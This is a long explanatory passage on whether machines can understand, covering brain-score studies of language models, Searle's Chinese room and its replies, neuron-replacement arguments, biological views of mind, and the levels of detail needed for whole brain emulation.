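A better objection is that starting a whole game uses many operations at once, so damage to one part is hard to interpret. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" largely accepts this. Disabling transistors would have been much more informative if the researchers had been able to make the chip repeat a single operation. Neuroscientists do try to isolate abilities. For example, they find the brain's language areas by comparing a person's brain activity while reading sentences with their activity while reading strings of made-up words. The study is therefore a stronger warning against collecting data without a hypothesis than against careful experiments.

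### Predicting brain activity from language models

Researchers can compare the brain with a language model even without knowing how the brain understands language. Volunteers read or listen to a text while functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood flow in small cubes of the brain called voxels, or while electrodes record its electrical activity. The researchers run the same text through a model and record the vectors in one of its layers. For each voxel, they find the weighted sum of the numbers in these vectors that best fits the recorded activity, then use it to predict the activity for text they held back. The correlation between predicted and real activity, usually adjusted for noise, is the model's "brain score".

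Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, did best overall. The researchers estimated a ceiling for how well any model could predict each set given the noise, and GPT2-XL reached close to 100% of the ceiling in two sets and 32% in the third. The ceilings in the first two sets were correlations of only 0.32 and 0.17, and a correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in a signal. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the brain recordings better, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain's language system also works by prediction. Even untrained models with random weights scored well above chance on the recordings.

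Much of this did not hold up when Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. The original tests held back sentences at random, so the researchers might fit the weights on one sentence of a passage and test them on the next. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. To show how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contained no information about language, only about which moments were close together in the same passage. It predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL or better.

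When they held back whole passages instead, the baseline's score fell to zero and GPT2-XL's fell but stayed above zero. They found that simple features accounted for over 80% of what GPT2-XL still predicted in each set of recordings. These features were the position of a word or sentence, the word rate (the number of words at a time) and, for one set, fixed word vectors that ignore context. Position and word rate alone explained over 98% of the untrained model's success. The link between brain scores and next-word prediction also disappeared among models that use context. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues had earlier added word senses and sentence structure to the simple features, which left only about 10% and 2% of GPT2-XL's predictions unexplained in two experiments.

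Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three sets of recordings, which had few participants and short texts. They reviewed 28 studies that used other recordings, and only one had held back data at random. Position may also partly reflect how the brain processes meaning, because in one of the sets brain activity rises as the meaning of a sentence builds up.

Newer results are mixed. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, used recordings of seven people listening to stories. They compared the model LLaMA2-7B with scores for 65 readable properties of each word, such as whether it has to do with people, landmarks or taste. The overlap between the two sets of predictions is

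shared = r²(LLM) + r²(properties) − r²(both together)

where r² is the share of variation that each explains. The values were 0.039, 0.028 and 0.039, so the shared part was 0.028, or 71% of what the LLM explained. This suggests that much of the match has to do with word meaning. However, the researchers added up the property scores over each scan, so the scores also reflect how many words the person heard, and the main comparison doesn't separate the two. The LLM also explained less than 4% of the variation in brain activity.

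Other evidence suggests that the match isn't only due to timing. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found the correlations only with models trained on human language. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that models each specialised for one of six cognitive domains better match the brain regions for that domain.

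Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a much stricter standard. Among other things, a model had to beat controls such as random features and reproduce patterns found when comparing one brain recording with another. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed. Repeated recordings in one dataset did pass the pattern test, so it can be passed. But in another dataset, comparisons between different people's brains failed it, so a model could fail without being especially unlike a brain.

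Merlin and Toneva (2026) went beyond correlation in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* by training small models to get worse at predicting brain activity while staying equally good at predicting words. Control models had the same training, but with the brain scans in scrambled order. Across more than 200 language tests, the altered models did worse overall, though the effect was weak or inconsistent for models based on GPT-2. Merlin and Toneva conclude that similarity to the brain matters for language ability. A simpler explanation is that information about meaning and grammar helps to predict brain activity, so training that removes whatever predicts brain activity also removes some of that information.

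Brain scores also don't keep rising as models become more capable. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion weights predict brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes a study in which the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed once the researchers accounted for those models' longer vectors.

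### What similarity to a brain can prove

Even a perfect brain score wouldn't show that a model works like a brain. On a sunny day, one could predict a quartz clock's reading from a sundial because both track the time, but they share no mechanism. Likewise, a model and a person following the same story both carry information about it. *Brittle Brain Encoding Poor Out of Distribution Generalization* (Harel, 2025) makes a similar point about a games console, whose memory contains everything in the game but in a form quite unlike a brain's. In vision research, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that two systems can classify objects in quite different ways and still score as highly similar.

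A machine's differences from the brain show that it lacks intelligence only if intelligence requires a feature the machine is missing. Aeroplanes, for example, have no feathers but can still fly. Which biological details matter is a separate question, which people who simulate brains have to face directly. But the differences do affect how much we can infer from behaviour. When two systems are built alike, similar behaviour probably has similar causes, and we can't assume this about a person and an LLM.

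### Infants, animals and machines

Researchers have studied animal minds without first settling on a theory of intelligence. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide worms, which the birds prefer, and peanuts, which keep longer. Jays that had learned that worms rot searched for worms after four hours but for peanuts after five days. Jays that had never found rotten worms still searched for worms after five days. The experimenters had removed the food before each search, so the birds couldn't be following its smell. We can reasonably conclude that the jays remembered what they had hidden, where, and roughly how long ago. Psychologists study babies in a similar way, for instance by measuring whether they look longer at events that seem physically impossible.

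Researchers can run these experiments without defining intelligence if they find a situation in which rival explanations predict different behaviour. They can test machines in the same way, as Melanie Mitchell recommends, as long as they watch for tests that suit people and unfairly disadvantage machines.

Some kinds of evidence are weaker for machines, though. A jay's nervous system shares an ancestor with ours, and jays don't learn from human writing. An LLM has trained on an enormous amount of writing by people who understood their subjects, so it would probably write "I see why that works" whether or not it understood. The same words from a three-year-old would be much better evidence of understanding.

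Training on human output still doesn't disqualify a machine. Children also repeat explanations they have heard from adults, sometimes before they understand them. A teacher who suspects this will ask about a case the explanation didn't cover. The same check works on a model if the answer really is new. We should therefore discount a machine's talk about its own understanding more heavily than a child's, but give its solutions to new problems as much weight as anyone else's.

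### How thermometers improved without a definition of temperature

The history of the thermometer, which the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature*, shows how people can get better at measuring something they can't yet define. Around 1600, people judged heat mainly by touch, which is unreliable. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. The first instruments were glass tubes in which a liquid moved as trapped air expanded or shrank. People trusted these tubes because the readings mostly agreed with touch, and then used them to correct touch where it went wrong.

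To add a scale, instrument makers needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. But without a thermometer, nobody could check that water always boils at the same temperature. They assumed it roughly did, built better thermometers, and used them to measure how the boiling point varies with air pressure.

Thermometers containing different liquids gave different readings. If a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer both read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, the alcohol one reads only about 44 when the mercury one reads 50. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose between types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed noticeably, while air thermometers agreed well. Soon afterwards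 Lord Kelvin used the new theory of heat to define temperature independently of any particular substance, and gas thermometers turned out to match his definition closely.

Researchers can apply Regnault's check to tests of machine intelligence. Two tests of the same ability should roughly agree, and changing an irrelevant detail shouldn't change the result. By this standard the tests are still at an early stage, since GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around it. There may still be something to measure, as there was when mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed, but someone has to work out which differences matter.

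Intelligence may not be a single quantity, as temperature turned out to be, but measurement can still help show when one idea is really two. Around 1760, Joseph Black noticed that melting ice absorbs heat while the thermometer's reading stays the same, so heat and temperature had to be different things. Chollet's distinction between skill and learning efficiency may be a similar step.

The comparison with a thermometer is also weak because developers train their models to score well on tests. A test of machine intelligence can therefore become less accurate as it becomes better known, so researchers have to keep developing new ones.

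## Is a simulation of thinking itself thinking?

The philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued that no test of behaviour could show that a computer understands, because it could answer every question as well as a person does and still understand nothing. He called the brain a machine and accepted that people might one day build a thinking machine out of other materials. But he rejected the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding, which he called "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). He did not object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

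### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Anyone who hears this will say that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't in the story. Schank's program could draw similar conclusions from stored information about restaurants, and supporters of strong AI held that it literally understood the stories.

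To test this claim, Searle imagined doing the program's work himself:

1. He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese.
2. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes.
3. The rules also tell him which Chinese symbols to pass back out.
4. Unknown to him, the three batches are background information about restaurants, a story, and questions about the story. The symbols he passes out are the answers.
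5. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. When he answers questions about a story in English, though, he knows what the words mean. A computer running the Chinese program does only what he does in the room, so the program doesn't make it understand Chinese either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts this as two premises and a conclusion:

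- If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
- Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
- Therefore, strong AI is false.

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) gave a more general version of his Chinese room argument. He argued that programs consist only of syntax, meaning rules for handling symbols by their form, while minds have semantics, meaning that their thoughts are about things. Because syntax isn't enough for semantics, he concluded, a program isn't enough for a mind. The Chinese room is meant to support the premise that syntax isn't enough.

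The argument doesn't depend on how good the program is. An LLM's calculations are mostly multiplication and addition, which a person could do with pencil and paper. At one step per second, that person would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token from a model with 100 billion weights. Kim argues in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* that the room persuades us partly because we picture a fixed rulebook in which "mountain" and "river" are unrelated shapes, whereas an LLM learns from data and represents related words in related ways. The room is therefore a poor picture of an LLM, but the person with the pencil would still see only numbers, and Kim doesn't claim to have refuted Searle's conclusion.

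### Does the whole room understand?

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rules, the stored symbols and his notes. The system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise all of it and do the calculations in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

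This answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand something the person doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample from the philosopher Jack Copeland, that parts of our brains solve the equations for catching a cricket ball, which few of us could solve ourselves. David Cole adds that the answers in Chinese aren't Searle's. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the program's reply needn't be true of Searle. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a separate mind. Similarly, a games console can run a clever character and a stupid one, both distinct from the console itself.

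Searle found the systems reply absurd. He objected that a stomach also takes things in, transforms them and passes them on, so by the same reasoning it would understand something. But functionalists don't credit everything that has inputs and outputs with understanding, and a stomach isn't organised in a way that would let it answer questions about a story. Searle's fairer complaint was that supporters of the reply simply insist that the system understands. Their evidence is that it gives good answers, but the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. The reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that any system understands.

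### Robots and simulated brains

Others suggested putting the computer inside a robot, with a camera to see hamburgers and arms to pick them up. Searle answered that they were conceding that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He also thought the robot wouldn't help. If the room were inside it, some of his symbols would come from the camera and some would move the arms, but he would only have more symbols to match and wouldn't know that he was steering a robot.

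Jerry Fodor replied that Searle had shown only that a man passing notes is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, not that every link is wrong. Tim Crane argued in the 1990s that if Searle also began to act among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols meant. On both accounts, meaning depends on more than the program, so strong AI as Searle defined it is false, but a robot might still be able to understand. The question of how symbols come to be about things is known as the symbol grounding problem.

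According to the brain-simulator reply, a program that simulated every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story would understand the story, because otherwise we would have to deny that the speaker does. Searle thought this an odd reply from supporters of strong AI, who had said that we could explain the mind without studying the brain. He then replaced the computer with a man who follows English instructions for opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes. Each connection in the network stands for a synapse, a junction between neurons, and turning the right valves produces an answer in Chinese. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of firing but lack the brain's power to produce thoughts about things.

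This example is weaker than the original room, where Searle could appeal to what he would know about himself. Here he relies on our sense that plumbing can't understand. Three centuries ago, Gottfried Leibniz similarly imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, in which a visitor would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would see only cells and chemicals, and brains do understand.

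Searle argues that a simulation of the brain wouldn't think, however detailed it was. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he accepts that a computer could simulate the brain's operations. But even an emulation of every molecule in the brain would still be a program, and a program can run on anything that goes through the right steps, including a computer built from toilet paper and small stones. Searle takes it as obvious that toilet paper and stones can't think, and concludes that the program can't be what enables the brain to think. A functionalist would deny that this is obvious. Searle thinks a machine would need the brain's causal powers, which adding detail to a simulation doesn't supply. Similarly, an artificial heart can pump blood even though it leaves out most of what is in a real one, while a computer model of a heart can't pump blood even if it is accurate to the last cell.

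### Storms, stomachs and sums

Searle pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asked why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He later added that you can't digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion.

These comparisons work only if understanding is like rain, which a simulation can't produce. But simulations can produce some real things. A program that simulates a chess grandmaster well enough will win real games. A simulated accountant's totals are real totals, and a valid proof from a simulated mathematician proves the theorem.

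In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, David Chalmers suggests a way to tell when a simulation of something is also a real instance of it. A system's causal organisation is the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if every system with the same causal organisation shares it. Digestion isn't one, because we could replace each part of a stomach with something that affects its neighbours in the same pattern and end up with a device that can't break down food. Adding seems to be one, since transistors and water valves can both add 2 and 2 if they have the right organisation. Chalmers argues that having a mind is also an organisational invariant.

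Searle denies that computers even add. He says that a computer will print "4" if you ask it for 2 plus 2, but it has no idea that "4" means 4. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed that adding machines don't literally add, and said that we add by using them. The same doubt applies to a chess program that Alan Turing described in 1948 for a person to carry out on paper. That person needn't know that the symbols stand for chess moves, so even if the moves might win the game, it isn't clear who, if anyone, is playing chess.

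These examples show that a correct result produced by a simulation is still a correct result. Whether simulated understanding is also real understanding depends on what understanding is. On an ability-based account, a simulated mechanic who could diagnose faults in real engines, including unfamiliar ones, would understand engines. On a model-based account, the mechanic would also need the right internal structure, which a simulation could reproduce because it is a matter of organisation. On both accounts, understanding is like arithmetic in that a simulation of it needn't leave out anything essential, whereas a simulated storm leaves out the water.

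Searle would say that the simulation leaves out whatever makes the structure about engines. He imagines getting bored in the room and deciding to treat the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as stock-market predictions, and nothing in the symbols determines who is right. This is a reasonable worry about a program considered on its own, since the same structure might describe both an engine and something else. But the program would then lack some connection with engines, and it's hard to see why only brain chemistry could provide it.

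### Waving a magnet in the dark

Scientific American printed Searle's 1990 article alongside *Could a Machine Think?*, a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. They agree with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and they doubt that traditional rule-based AI will ever produce a thinking machine. But they deny he has shown that syntax can't be enough for semantics. They think his conclusion rests about 90% on this premise, so that assuming it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

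They compare his argument with one that a critic could have made against James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic says that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces aren't enough for luminance. To prove it, the critic has a man wave a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this creates electromagnetic waves, yet the room stays dark. The critic is wrong, because the man is moving the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light.

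In the same way, a man shuffling symbols might be part of a process that we fail to recognise as understanding because it is so slow. Speed itself seems unlikely to be essential to intelligence, though some philosophers say it is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, meeting aliens who think a thousand times faster than us wouldn't show that we don't understand our own languages. The comparison shows that a process can seem obviously insufficient for something when it is in fact sufficient, and this holds whether or not speed is essential.

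Searle replied that light and symbols aren't alike, because electromagnetic waves are physical and have effects, while 0s and 1s are abstract and can do nothing except determine the next step of a program. The hardware does have physical effects, but according to strong AI, the hardware is irrelevant.

Chalmers parodies this reasoning with a recipe. A recipe is only words, words aren't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. The mistake is to confuse the recipe with the baking. Running a program is also a physical process, with a concrete causal organisation that different materials could share. Searle later objected that anything can count as running a program, since the molecules in a wall must be moving in some pattern that matches one. His critics answered that a computer, unlike a wall, would have gone through the different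 steps its program specifies if its input had been different.

Searle also adapted the room to neural networks by imagining a gym full of people who speak no Chinese and each do the work of one unit. Churchland and Churchland reply that no neuron in a brain understands English either. They add that a gym is much too small, because one person for each neuron and each connection would mean at least 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If someone did assemble them, the result would be a large, slow and strange brain, and Churchland and Churchland think we should assume that it could think. Their claim that the original room argument doesn't apply to neural networks is less convincing because, as Searle points out, one person could do all of a network's calculations one after another.

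### Replacing neurons one at a time

If causal organisation is what matters, a mind should survive a change of material. Chalmers (1995) argues for this in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* by imagining that surgeons replace all your neurons, one by one, with silicon chips. Each chip responds to every signal exactly as the neuron it replaced did, so your behaviour stays the same throughout.

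Suppose the final silicon brain has no experiences. They could have vanished all at once when the surgeons replaced some particular neuron, but it's hard to believe that one neuron among billions could matter so much. Or they could have faded gradually. At some point, you would look at a bright red apple and see only a dull pink, while sincerely insisting that it looked bright red. You would be awake and thinking clearly, yet completely wrong about your own experience. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes your experience wouldn't fade at all. He also imagines a switch that swaps part of the brain with its silicon copy. If the two produced different experiences, your experience would change with every flick of the switch and you would never notice.

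The argument assumes that a perfect replacement is possible. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allow only neurons and similar cells to have the required organisation. The principle also implies nothing about LLMs, which don't share the brain's detailed organisation.

Chalmers is arguing about experience, but it is easier to argue that understanding would survive. The chips preserve all your abilities and the organisation of any internal model. If understanding consists of having certain abilities or the right internal model, you would still understand whatever you understood before, even if your experience faded. The rest of Chalmers's argument is needed only if understanding consists partly of experience.

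The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines the neuron-replacement thought experiment with the Chinese room. A disease destroys the neurons of a man called Otto, and surgeons replace them with artificial ones that Searle controls by radio from his room, following rules. Otto keeps talking as before. Searle has no idea what Otto is talking about, but Searle's ignorance is not evidence about what Otto understands. To defend his view, Searle would have to say that Otto gradually stops meaning anything by his words. Zenon Pylyshyn described this result in 1980 as an objection to Searle.

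Otto's artificial neurons exchange real signals with the rest of his body, unlike a simulation of his whole brain on one computer. In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) argues that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it, just as it can simulate a furnace without heating anything. Chalmers can agree about the furnace, since heating isn't an organisational invariant, but he disagrees that cognition is like heating in this respect.

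### Does understanding depend on being alive?

Searle called his view biological naturalism and held that brains cause minds much as stomachs digest food. For example, a chemical called angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire, which causes some kinds of thirst. Searle allowed that another material might have equivalent powers, as an electric motor can match the power of a petrol engine.

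But he didn't say which of the brain's powers matter. Churchland and Churchland note that a brain also has the power to smell bad when it rots, and that requiring a machine to have all the brain's powers would be like requiring an aeroplane to lay eggs as birds do. They describe chips built by Carver Mead and his colleagues at Caltech, which copy the circuitry of a cat's retina and a barn owl's inner ear. The chips respond to real light and sound and produce output very similar to that of the real organs, though they use none of the brain's chemicals.

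A better biological argument starts from what living things have to do. A cell constantly uses energy to maintain and rebuild itself, and it dies if it stops, while a computer can sit unplugged for a year and then start up again. Engineers also keep software separate from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines, but brains have no such division. When a neuron fires, it uses energy, produces waste and may change its own structure. The brain may therefore contain no program to copy, and perhaps no chip could do everything a neuron does unless it was also alive.

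The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a similar argument in 2025 and 2026. He holds that the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive by predicting and regulating its state, and that conscious experience is rooted in this task. A simulated metabolism does not keep anything alive, just as a simulated storm does not make anyone wet, so he thinks computation alone is unlikely to produce consciousness.

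If Seth is right, it may never be possible to make the perfect chips that surgeons use in Chalmers's thought experiment. But Seth's conclusion is about consciousness, and he accepts that machines could become more intelligent without becoming conscious. Most objections to silicon neurons that appeal to metabolism are also about consciousness rather than intelligence. Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding, though by 2010 he was describing its conclusion in terms of consciousness.

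Evan Thompson and other philosophers connect life to understanding by arguing that things have meaning only for a being with something at stake. On their view, sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to survive, whereas nothing matters to a chatbot. This may well explain how meaning first arose in nature, but it is less plausible that understanding a thermostat requires being mortal.

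Critics of the biological view argue that natural selection works on behaviour, so if something could behave exactly as we do without understanding anything, selection could never have favoured understanding. However, selection can only use the mechanisms that are available. Our hearts are made of muscle, even though a plastic pump can also move blood. Similarly, understanding might be how evolution produced behaviour that a computer produces in some other way.

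### Can there be understanding without experience?

If understanding requires consciousness, the biological arguments about consciousness apply to understanding too. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue in *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026) that it doesn't, because meaning is different from the experience of meaning. They give the example of mathematicians such as Évariste Galois, who introduced the idea of a group and with it many facts about groups, most of which nobody had yet thought of. They conclude that a structure of meaning can exist without anyone experiencing it, and that an LLM can respond to such a structure. They agree with Searle that his Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but their reason is that its rulebook contains no model of how meanings are related.

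The example of groups is not enough to support the argument, because a textbook also contains a good deal of group theory without understanding any of it. The important question is whether an LLM uses the structure to work out its answers, and only evidence about real models can establish that. Consciousness, at least, is clearly not enough for understanding. The man in the Chinese room is fully conscious but, as Kim points out, has almost none of the internal structure that understanding Chinese would require.

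On the other side, the physicist Roger Penrose has said that in ordinary usage "intelligence" requires understanding and "understanding" requires some awareness. Usage is weak evidence that understanding requires awareness, because it developed when people could talk only to conscious beings. Tim Crane argued in 2026 that AI systems don't think because they lack a single point of view, and his argument does not rely on usage. If he is right, and having a point of view means having experiences, nothing without experiences can understand. But someone who defines understanding by abilities or internal models will ask why a point of view is necessary. Chen and colleagues' 2026 example of the bowling ball and the peppercorn supports only the weaker claim that experience can improve understanding.

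However, people can understand something without experiencing anything. A mechanic who is fast asleep still understands engines. Searle allowed for such cases by requiring only that a mental state could become conscious, but it isn't obvious what that possibility adds. Even when people do have an experience, it may not explain what they can do. Daniel Tammet, who can recite pi to thousands of digits, reports seeing colours that reveal the next digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that unconscious processing may produce both the digit and the colour. The bowling ball may be a similar case. The benefit of seeing it next to the peppercorn could be the ability to compare the Sun and the Earth at a glance, and a machine might gain the same ability from an accurate internal model.

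Some kinds of understanding, such as understanding grief, probably need experience, and others probably don't. The doctor can ask whether the model's diagnosis depends on how the disease works without asking whether the model feels anything. In Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, Robert Wright gives a practical reason to keep the two questions separate. If we define understanding to include experience, he argues, we may never find out whether a machine understands, because we have no way of knowing whether it has experiences.

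## How much of a brain would a simulation have to reproduce?

Someone who disagrees with Searle and thinks a simulated brain could understand things still has to decide what to simulate. A human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, and each contains ion channels, proteins and genes that might affect what the person thinks. No computer could keep track of every atom, so any simulation has to leave something out.

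What a brain simulation can leave out depends on its purpose. Fidelity is how closely a model matches its target, and we can judge it only at a particular level of detail and for a particular use. The London Underground map shows the order of the stations and where the lines meet but distorts the distances, so it is an excellent model for changing trains and a poor one for deciding whether to walk.

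Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give the example of weather forecasting. A forecaster could use statistics about previous days' temperature and rain, or simulate the movement of the air. Both methods might predict tomorrow's weather equally well, but the simulation should do better in unusual conditions because it includes more of the causes.

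### Eleven levels of detail

*Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), gives the best-known list of options. The plan is to scan a particular brain in fine detail and build software that behaves in essentially the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom think this would take little understanding of the brain as a whole. Engineers would need to know how each part responds to its neighbours, and the behaviour of the whole would follow. Jonas and Kording's simulation of the 6502 chip worked this way. It ran Donkey Kong by simulating the chip's transistors, none of which is specific to the game.

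The roadmap describes eleven levels at which one could build the model. From level 4 to level 10, each adds detail to the one before it.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Rough number in a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level information processing, as in traditional AI | 100–1,000 modules |
| 2. Brain regions | Which regions connect to which | 10⁷ connections |
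| 3. Populations of neurons | The average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections |
| 4. Spiking neurons | When each neuron fires, and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁵ connections |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10¹⁶ variables |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10¹⁸ variables |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active | 10¹⁹ variables |
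| 8. Protein complexes | The states of proteins that have joined together | 10²⁰ variables |
| 9. Locations of complexes | Where these proteins are inside the cell | 10²¹ variables |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and movement of each molecule | 10²⁵ molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules | Up to 10²⁶ atoms |

The levels near the top need less computing power but more understanding of the brain. To build a level 1 model, someone would have to work out what each module of the brain computes, which nobody knows. The physics at level 10 is much better understood, but there are far too many molecules to simulate.

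Sandberg and Bostrom's plan relies on the brain having an intermediate level at which one can predict what happens without tracking the detail below. They call this scale separation, and theories of emergence use a similar idea called coarse-graining. Computers have this property, since one can predict what a program will do from its 0s and 1s while ignoring the electrons in the chip. Turbulent water lacks it because small swirls keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation isn't feasible if no level of the brain has this property.

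There is some evidence that small things matter in a brain. In one experiment, stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed. This shows that a simulation should include individual neurons, but not that it needs individual molecules, which constantly move about at random in a warm brain. If someone's ability to add depended on the exact position of one molecule, they would hardly ever get the same answer twice.

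In an informal poll, the experts at the workshop mostly favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. They mention cells other than neurons, and chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave.

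Randal Koene, who also attended the workshop, later said that the roadmap wasn't really a roadmap. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), he complains that it concentrates on scanning the brain's structure and doesn't explain how to work out what an unknown component does. The roadmap itself gives an example of the problem. Some synapses are "silent", which means they don't respond to signals until something activates them. They look the same as working synapses under an electron microscope, so even a perfect picture of the wiring would leave out something that a simulation needs.

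### Counting the variables

The numbers in the table come from simple multiplication. For a model of spiking neurons (level 4), Sandberg and Bostrom start with 10¹¹ neurons and assume about 10⁴ synapses for each:

10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ synapses = 10¹⁵ synapses

They allow four variables for the changing state of each synapse, so the model has 4 × 10¹⁵ variables, 40,000 times as many as the weights in a 100-billion-weight LLM. If each variable takes one byte, and the program uses another four bytes per synapse to record which neurons it connects, the model needs 8 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 8,000 terabytes.

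At level 5, the model divides every neuron into short sections, or compartments, because the voltage at the tip of a branch can differ from the voltage in the cell body. With roughly one compartment for each synapse and ten variables in each compartment, the total is

10¹⁵ compartments × 10 variables = 10¹⁶ variables

This is only 2.5 times as many as before, but the program has to update them more often. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10,000 updates a second rather than 1,000, since ion channels can open in a tenth of a millisecond.

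Adding proteins makes a much bigger difference. Level 7 has ten times as many compartments and about 1,000 chemicals in each:

10¹⁶ compartments × 10³ chemicals = 10¹⁹ variables

If synapses can learn properly only when the model includes their proteins, an emulation needs about a thousand times more memory, 10 million terabytes instead of 10,000. About 200 chemicals take part in changing the strength of synapses. But Sandberg and Bostrom think that many of them may be backups for a few basic functions, in which case a handful of variables could replace them all.

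These are all order-of-magnitude guesses, as Sandberg and Bostrom say. Later estimates for spiking neurons, at least, are not wildly different. The roadmap's level 4 figure works out to 80 kilobytes per human neuron, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 15 to 30 kilobytes per mouse neuron in a fairly simple model.

### Copying a person, making a human-like mind and making something intelligent

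How much of this detail is necessary depends on which of three things one wants to make.

Copying a particular person is the most demanding goal. The strengths of someone's synapses probably store their memories, so a copy would have to get an enormous number of individual synapses right. Linssen and Koene point out that a reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain seems to have missed some synapses. In a copy of a person, such errors could erase memories, much as a head injury can.

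Imitating what the person says would not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine an LLM trained on a person's diary. It might write convincingly in the person's style, but if asked about a childhood event that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make up something plausible. A real emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

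Simulating a human-like mind would take less data than copying a particular person's. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a "species generic" emulation, and require it to show the full range of human behaviour and ability to learn. Its builders could use typical patterns of wiring instead of one person's exact synapses, and the emulation could acquire its own memories, as a child does. But they might still need just as much detail about how synapses work. Sandberg and Bostrom predict that an emulation whose synapses couldn't change would be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories.

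An intelligent machine doesn't have to copy the brain at all, unless only brain-like processes can produce intelligence. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, says that there is no generic human brain to copy and that human-level intelligence covers a range. A machine only has to get within that range, by whatever method works.

The three aims also call for different tests. To check a copy, Linssen and Koene would compare its neurons' activity with the original's, such as how often they fire and how closely they synchronise. They would then test the copy's memory, attention, language and movement, and ask it about events that only the original would remember. The copy should match the original's scores, even low ones, so a copy of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

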